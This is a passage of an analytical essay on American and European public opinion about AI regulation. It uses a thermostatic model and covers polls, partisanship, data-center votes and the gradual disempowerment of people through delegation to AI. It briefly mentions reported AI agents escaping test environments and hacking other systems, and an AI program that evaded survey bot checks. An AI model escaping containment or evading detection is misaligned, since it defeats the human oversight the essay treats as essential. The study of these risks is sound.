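| Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March 2026 | 65 | 8 |
| | June–July 2026 | 68 | 8 |
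| Do you want more or less regulation of AI? (Navigator Research) | December 2025 | 60 | – |
| | October 2026 | 66 | 12 |

All three series rise slightly. Annenberg's increase could easily be due to chance. Among the 1,241 people it interviewed both times, the increase was 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to +7.1. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share answering "no" grew by 5 points, while the share answering "yes" fell by only 2. The rest of the increase came from a drop in the share of people without an opinion.

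Results from different pollsters can't be combined into a longer series. In June 2026, a poll for The Center Square, a news service, found that 45% of registered voters thought there was too little regulation of AI, while Annenberg found 68% at about the same time. Nearly a fifth of The Center Square's respondents chose none of the three answers, compared with 1% of Annenberg's. In October, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reported a figure of 76% from a University of Southern California survey. Combining that with the Center Square poll would appear to show a 31-point jump in demand for regulation in four months.

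In a 2023 Pew survey, 67% of respondents were concerned that regulation of generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, would not go far enough (Governing, 2023). In a 2024 Pew survey that asked about AI in general, the figure was 58% (Bevan, 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*). Demand for regulation may have eased after Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, but the change in subject could account for the whole drop.

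### Has worry been rising?

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest series on worry about AI. Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| More concerned than excited (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
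| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

The national figure jumped in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has hardly moved since. Worry has risen in the past year on other measures. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. It was 53% in September, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

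These disagreements matter because researchers need a stand-in for P*. If Pew's figure is a good stand-in, P* has been flat since 2023, and something else, possibly policy, must explain the growing demand for regulation. If Quinnipiac's is better, worry rose by 11 points while demand rose by 5, so worry alone may explain the increase in demand.

Pew's question probably misses some of the increase, because someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is alarmed now gives the same answer both times. The share of people who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose in all three pollsters' surveys. It went from 64% to 71% in Pew's between 2024 and 2026 and, over one year, from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's and from 73% to 79% in Gallup's.

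AI has also become more salient. Navigator asks people to choose five priorities for the president and Congress, and the share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. That is about the same as the shares for crime and taxes, though far below the 61% who chose inflation. The thermostatic response is strongest on salient issues, so a weak response to AI policy in 2025 would not have been surprising.

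### What have governments done?

American policy has moved both toward and away from regulating AI. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. Later that year, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws regulating AI.

The federal moves loosened regulation, and demand for regulation rose afterward. But Quinnipiac's first poll came three months after Trump revoked the order, so there is no earlier result to compare it with. The December order fell between its two polls, but worry also rose sharply in that period and could also explain the increased demand.

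It is also unclear whose rules people have in mind when pollsters ask about "the government". When Annenberg asked which level of government should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. Someone who had heard about California's law could reasonably disagree with someone who had heard about Trump's order about which way policy was moving.

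The federal government came closest to tightening AI policy on September 29, 2026, when Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. If people respond to the accord as they do to a defense budget, demand for more regulation should have eased soon after the announcement, before the companies had acted on it.

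High demand in October doesn't show that people ignored the accord, because Navigator's previous reading was ten months earlier. Demand could have climbed above 66% by September and then eased, or it could still have been climbing. Many people may also not count voluntary promises as regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported *requiring* AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

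The European Union offers a cleaner test because its rules are binding and took effect on a known date. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover, according to a report in The Next Web that month. If Europeans respond thermostatically, they should want fewer additional rules once they see the Commission using these powers.

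Four months is too short to expect much, since early enforcement attracts little attention. That could soon change. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, as early as this month. The investigations could reduce demand for stricter rules by showing Europeans that the current ones are being enforced. They could also increase it, because the cases concern AI agents that escaped their test environments and hacked other systems.

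Comparisons with China are less useful. The polling company Ipsos found in 2024 that 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, but this difference doesn't show how either public responds when policy changes. The thermostatic response may also be weaker in China, where the government restricts the press.

### Has AI become a partisan issue?

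Party affiliation now affects whether Americans trust the government to regulate AI. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked people how confident they were that the US government could regulate AI effectively.

| Little or no confidence (%) | 2024 (Biden) | February 2026 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 70 | 61 |
| Democrats | 54 | 74 |
| All adults | 62 | 67 |

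The two parties swapped places when the presidency changed hands, while the national figure moved by only 5 points. Worry about AI shifted in a similar way. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, but by 2025 the parties were level.

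Democrats do not seem to distrust regulators in general. In a 2025 Pew survey described by Mahoning Matters (2025), 54% of Democrats had a positive view of the European Union's ability to regulate AI, while only 36% trusted the United States to do it. Some Democrats who say the government has done "too little" may therefore be expressing their opinion of the Trump administration.

But the parties differ much less on whether AI needs more regulation.

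| Share who want more regulation (%) | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77 | 61 | 53 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80 | 61 | 58 |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74 | 56 | 61 |

Most Republicans are not content with how much the Trump administration regulates AI, which suggests that loyalty to Trump does not decide their views on the matter. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of Republicans who thought the government had done the right amount fell from 38% to 31%, though that change is suggestive at best because each survey included only about 500 Republicans.

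Americans don't clearly trust either party more on AI. In an AP-NORC poll from late September, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). So Americans use party to judge who is regulating AI, but they don't yet seem to use it to decide how much regulation they want.

Since the parties are not yet known for different AI policies, people can learn little about the direction of policy from the president's party. The accord could help separate responses to policy from responses to party, because a Republican president agreed to what looks like more oversight. Demand for oversight should ease in both parties if people are responding to policy, while a drop only among Republicans would more likely reflect trust in Trump.

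### Were the data-center votes about AI?

The sharpest change in American opinion on AI concerns data centers. Annenberg asked people whether they would support or oppose new ones in their area.

| Share who oppose new data centers in their area (%) | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49 | 61 |
| Democrats | 57 | 69 |
| Independents | 51 | 53 |
| Republicans | 39 | 54 |

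An increase of 12 points in four months is far too large to be due to chance, and it also appears when Annenberg compares each person's two answers. Voters acted on these views on November 3, siding against data centers in nearly all of 41 local measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The news outlet Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents elsewhere complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

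Annenberg's figures suggest that opposition to data centers depends more on local costs than on opinions about AI. Opposition grew by 12 points while the share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%. Heavy AI users and people who never use AI also differ greatly in their views of the technology, but hardly at all in their views of data centers.

| Summer 2026 (%) | Heavy users of AI | People who don't use AI |
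|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to affect the country negatively | 29 | 54 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 60 | 64 |

Still, the votes were probably about more than water and electricity. In the University of Southern California survey, 71% of Americans said they did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society when they develop data centers. Voters who expect a company to break its promises may reject a project even if its stated effects seem acceptable. Adults under 30 are also the group most opposed to data centers and most likely to expect AI to harm the country.

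Opposition to data centers comes closest to negative feedback of all the evidence on AI. As companies build more data centers, people want fewer of them, and they have a way to stop construction. But the public would be responding to what companies are building, not to a change in how the government regulates AI. Annenberg's national figures also can't show whether opposition grew most in places where companies were building. If it grew equally everywhere, people were probably responding to national news or campaigning rather than to construction near them.

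### Why do people use what they worry about?

AI use has grown alongside the worry. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its products had 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in October that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in early 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although the question had changed slightly.

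Many people who use AI also want more regulation of it. In October, 73% of daily users told the University of Southern California that the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and Navigator found that 57% of people who love the technology wanted more regulation. These positions are consistent because a person who stops using a chatbot loses its help at once and has almost no effect on how companies develop AI, whereas a law would apply to every company. Someone can likewise use a chatbot every day and vote against a nearby data center, because the chatbot works just as well if the company builds somewhere else.

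Some AI use is also barely voluntary. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of Americans read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not anyone asks for them. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of whether the public accepts how AI is developing.

Growing familiarity doesn't seem to be making people more comfortable either. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than older people do, yet their worry has risen fastest. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Use also may not be growing steadily. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share of Americans who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. Summer holidays could explain some of this change.

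### A response to policy or to AI itself?

The simplest explanation for the American polls is that the public's preferred level of regulation has risen as AI has changed. People have seen more capable systems, heard warnings about agents escaping human control and come to expect more job losses. Rules that seemed sufficient for the chatbots of 2023 may seem inadequate for AI that can hack a computer system, even if none of those rules have been repealed. The rise in demand for regulation would then resemble the rise in demand for defense spending after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

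A rise in support for regulation could hide a thermostatic response. Suppose the accord satisfied enough people to lower net support for more regulation by 5 points, while news about AI agents raised it by 8 over the same months. Polls would show a 3-point increase, and the accord would seem to have had no effect. Pollsters could detect the response only by measuring both worry about AI and demand for regulation shortly before and after the policy changed.

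So far, there has been little change in federal policy whose effect the surveys could measure. Trump revoked Biden's order before the repeated questions began, and the accord is voluntary and only two months old. A third Annenberg survey would allow the first comparison of answers to the same question before and after the accord, with many of the same people responding. If demand fell among Democrats as well as Republicans while worry stayed high, that would be the first good evidence of a thermostatic response to AI policy.

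## Would the public notice and resist gradual delegation to AI?

Most polls on AI policy are about rules, but governments, firms and individuals can hand decisions to AI systems without changing any rule. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose most of their influence over society through many small handovers, each sensible at the time, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

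A benefits office might start by using AI to sort applications, and then to draft decisions for officials to sign. Because the drafts are usually right, officials stop checking them closely. The office then lets the AI approve simple claims by itself, and doesn't replace experienced caseworkers when they retire. Each step saves money, and an office that refused would be slower than its neighbors, so AI can end up running the benefits system without anyone having decided that it should.

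Kulveit and colleagues also stress that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. States need people to pay taxes and staff offices, and firms need workers and customers. Governments therefore have a reason to keep people fairly content even between elections. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens. People would still vote, but politicians might rely on AI to recommend and write new laws and to interpret existing ones. Voters would also form their opinions in a culture that AI increasingly produces. On this account, we can't rely on public opinion as an outside check on delegation to AI, because delegation weakens that check too.

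When the thermostatic model is applied to AI, the policy level, P, is the amount of decision-making that people have handed to AI. The preferred level, P*, is the amount they would be content to hand over, and R is negative when they think AI decides too much. If the public responds thermostatically and governments listen, growing delegation should provoke opposition.

### Replies to the argument

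Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out organized resistance. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the rioters who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He accepts that these revolts often had only brief effects, so they are better evidence that people resist new technology than that resistance works. He also expects countries with different institutions to take different paths. If he is right, people in one country could learn from what went wrong in another.

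A forum reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that slow change gives people time to understand the problem and respond. It also argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, a few people gaining power is more likely than everyone losing it. And if AI makes better decisions than people, handing decisions over could be good. If the public came to agree, P* would rise along with delegation, and a lack of resistance would mean that people were getting what they wanted.

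But extra time helps only if people can still act at the end of it. A commenter on Kulveit's follow-up post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, describes a fallacy in which specialists in one part of society assume another part will solve the problem. For example, an economist might count on voters to correct the economy while economic changes weaken voters' control over the government.

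*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence on AI or temporary delegation is not permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have lost any realistic way to regain their influence. A public that noticed the delegation late could therefore still recover, if it could still take back the decisions at that point.

### How much have governments handed over?

The US government publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), the total rose from 1,757 in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, and agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the 2025 uses. An earlier report by Congress's auditors, GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), found that uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

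Some of this growth comes from better reporting. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that 21 agencies submitted uses in 2023 and 41 did in 2025. FedScoop reports that NASA listed 425 uses, about 2,260% more than the year before. That implies NASA added about 400 uses, more than a fifth of the government-wide increase.

FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the Justice Department called its AI inventory incomplete, since legal restrictions had led it to withhold some information.

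Even a complete inventory would measure AI use rather than delegation. It counts a program that summarizes documents the same as one that helps decide whom the police investigate. An agency can also give an AI system more authority without adding an entry, by letting officials check its work less often.

On September 11, 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI assistant called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised tenders "100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). However, the decree appointing the government made Rama responsible for Diella, the Tirana Times reports.

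Diella seems to have decided very little so far. Eleven months after the announcement, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still said that Diella would "eventually" evaluate tenders. In October 2026 a minister said the government would start using AI in procurement that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders.

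If the public responds to what it hears about, it could react strongly to a symbolic appointment and miss a much larger change in how offices work. Albania's AI minister made headlines around the world, though it apparently decided almost nothing. American agencies, meanwhile, added more than 1,800 entries to an inventory of AI uses that few people read.

### Which decisions do people accept from AI?

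Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran an experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, covering taxes, welfare benefits and bail risk assessments. In some versions officials did the work, and in others AI did it, with clear advantages. Some of the AI versions added a warning that the government would come to depend on AI, that people would struggle to challenge its decisions or that its reasoning would be hard to understand.

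After each description, the researchers asked whether the state should use more AI, less AI, or the same amount. The answers are close to a measure of R for delegation.

| What people read | Wanted more AI (%) | Wanted less AI (%) | Feeling of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 45 | – | 4.1 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 23 | – | 4.5 |
| AI does it, with benefits and one of the warnings | – | 66–71 | 5.4 |

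The share of people wanting more AI halved when they read that AI was already doing the work, as the thermostatic model predicts. But the description also made people feel less in control, which may have changed P*, their preferred level of AI use. Trust in government rose too, so people seem to have welcomed the better service but disliked how the government provided it.

The warnings had a much larger effect, and the results held for taxes, welfare and bail. Wuttke and colleagues expect governments to run into "failure by success", in which early benefits encourage wider use of AI until people become aware of the risks and turn against it.

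The experiment shows how people react once they know about delegation, which is the easier part of the question. The researchers kept each description on the screen for at least 30 seconds, and nobody argued against the warnings. In ordinary life, people may never hear about the change, or may hear about it from a government that mentions only the shorter waiting times.

The 45% who wanted more AI also matter, because if many people start out thinking government uses too little of it, delegation could grow for some time before most of them want it to stop.

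### Does delegation meet the five requirements?

The table applies the five requirements of a working feedback loop to delegation.

| What the loop needs | Evidence that delegation meets it | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| People can see the change | Albania announced its AI minister, and the US publishes an inventory | The inventory counts uses rather than decisions and leaves out firms and individuals |
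| Information reaches people | AI became a higher political priority for Americans during 2026 | Much news about AI concerns data centers and new products, which reveals little about who makes decisions |
| The preferred level stays steady | American worry about AI has not fallen as use has grown | People adapt to slow changes, and users come to depend on AI |
| Someone who can act receives the signal | Several pollsters ask repeatedly about AI regulation | Their questions do not ask how many decisions AI should make, and no single body is in charge of delegation |
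| The government acts on the signal | Local voters have blocked data centers | Agencies that lose trained staff cannot easily take decisions back, and firms make many of the choices |

Visibility and government action look like the weakest points. Congress sets the defense budget as one sum on a known date, but thousands of managers and millions of users decide how much to delegate to AI, mostly without announcing it.

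A government also controls only part of society's delegation to AI. Suppose delegation grows by 5 points a year, and 1 of those points comes from government offices. If the government responded to public opinion by freezing its own use of AI, delegation would still grow by 4 points a year. To slow it further, the government would have to regulate firms, and people who want less AI in government may not want new limits on the tools they use themselves.

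### Why people might push back

The public could resist delegation to AI by reacting to its consequences, even without noticing the delegation itself. Job losses are the most likely trigger, because the people who lose work know it at once. Most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Jedlička points out that many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than workers displaced by earlier automation. Hollywood's writers, he notes, have already demanded rules on AI through their union. He adds that what people believe caused layoffs may matter more than the actual cause, so a company that blamed AI for job cuts it would have made anyway could still turn people against AI.

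A serious failure could have the same effect as the warnings in the British experiment. If an AI system wrongly cut off benefits for thousands of families, news reports would explain how the benefits office had come to depend on it and why people could not appeal. In the experiment, majorities wanted less AI after reading a single paragraph about such risks, and a scandal would bring far more coverage of them.

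A clear divide between the parties would also help voters notice gradual delegation, because they could judge the direction of change by who was in power. American parties are not yet clearly divided on AI, and if they were, party loyalty could shrink the national response.

A single law would be easier to oppose than a gradual change. Few people would notice an office checking fewer of its AI's decisions, but a bill to abolish human review of benefit claims would have a name and a scheduled vote. The data-center measures show that voters will act on AI when they get a yes-or-no question about a local issue.

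Delegation may also happen too fast for people to get used to it. One commenter on Kulveit's follow-up post thinks disempowerment could take between a few months and a few years. Faster change would widen the gap between what people have and what they regard as normal, though it would leave fewer elections for correcting course.

The backlash against large technology companies is an encouraging precedent, because those companies also grew through users' choices rather than voters'. They were among the most trusted institutions in the mid-2010s, according to a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and a backlash in many countries then led to heavy regulation. But the companies were already very powerful when opinion turned.

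### Why they might not

Most handovers to AI improve something. People who get a quick, correct answer from a benefits office have no obvious reason to ask who decided it, and they would notice if they lost the service. The harms that worried people in the British experiment, such as dependence and the loss of human skill, build up inside organizations, where the public can't see them.

People may also stay nominally in charge for a long time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will probably have to compete with teams that combine people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient, they could win even when their work no longer reflects what people value. An official would still sign each decision, so there would be no legal handover for newspapers to report.

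By the time a failure attracts attention, delegation may be hard to reverse. An office that has laid off its caseworkers cannot quickly rehire them, just as a government cannot quickly unwind a mature pension system. Voters might demand less delegation and get only a new appeals form or a promise of human oversight by officials who no longer know how to do the work. Public anger could then fade even though AI was making as many decisions as before.

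Firms would face pressure from competitors to keep delegating, regardless of public opinion. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about dependence, governments would also have less reason to listen to the public as they came to need people less. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, makes a similar argument in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She thinks elections and the threat of strikes could formally remain but lose most of their effect.

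The public seems likely to resist particular uses of AI that cause visible harm or come up for a vote, but much less likely to resist the growth of delegation as a whole. Resistance to particular uses could still slow delegation considerably, since companies and officials would learn to avoid the uses that anger people, though they could also learn to make the same changes more quietly.

### Could AI change the loop itself?

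Many Americans already get information from the AI summaries at the top of search results. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news, and 45% had at least one significant problem. Random errors would give people a less accurate idea of what government is doing and so weaken their response to it. Errors that consistently understated delegation to AI would do more damage, but the study did not test for that.

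AI could also contaminate online polls. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI program that posed as a survey respondent and passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch careless or automated answers. His result doesn't show how often this happens in real polls. Researchers test the thermostatic model by looking at changes in opinion, so a growing share of fake answers would matter more than a fixed one. It could be mistaken for a change in what people want.

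AI can also make government easier to follow. Soroka and Wlezien's team trained a machine-learning tool on newspaper coverage, and journalists could use similar tools to search contracts and official notices for signs that an agency had given AI more authority. Journalists would still need the agency to publish those documents.

### What researchers could measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, since people cannot control laws they cannot understand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sketches a scale of human influence from 0 to 1 but does not specify how that influence is distributed among people.

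Testing the thermostatic model requires a narrower measure of delegation. Researchers could choose a fixed list of decisions, such as benefit refusals, tax audits and contract awards, and estimate each year what share of them AI makes without meaningful human review. They should check any agency's claim that officials review everything, for example by slipping cases with known mistakes into the workload and counting how many the officials catch.

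The index would depend heavily on how researchers weighted the decisions. Suppose AI settles 40% of a million tax queries and 5% of 100,000 bail decisions. The index would be about 37% if researchers weighted every decision equally, but 22.5% if they gave the two categories equal weight.

| How much one bail decision counts | Share of decision-making handed to AI |
|---|---|
| The same as one tax query | 37% |
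| As much as 50 tax queries | 11% |

Researchers should therefore publish the separate figures as well as the total. They should also record how long it would take each agency to resume doing the work itself, because a handover that an agency could reverse in a week is less worrying than one that would take ten years to undo.

Pollsters could then ask every year whether the government leaves too many decisions to AI, too few or about the right number, and ask the same about companies. Wlezien needed fifteen years of data to study one country's budgets, but researchers could get an answer sooner if many countries published comparable figures.

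The polls should also include a question that does not depend on current policy, as a stand-in for P*. For example, they could ask whether a human should make the final decision when the government refuses someone benefits. Pollsters should also ask whether people think AI makes more government decisions than it did a year ago. If the index rises and demand for less delegation does not, the answers would help distinguish people who have not noticed the change from people who have noticed and don't mind.
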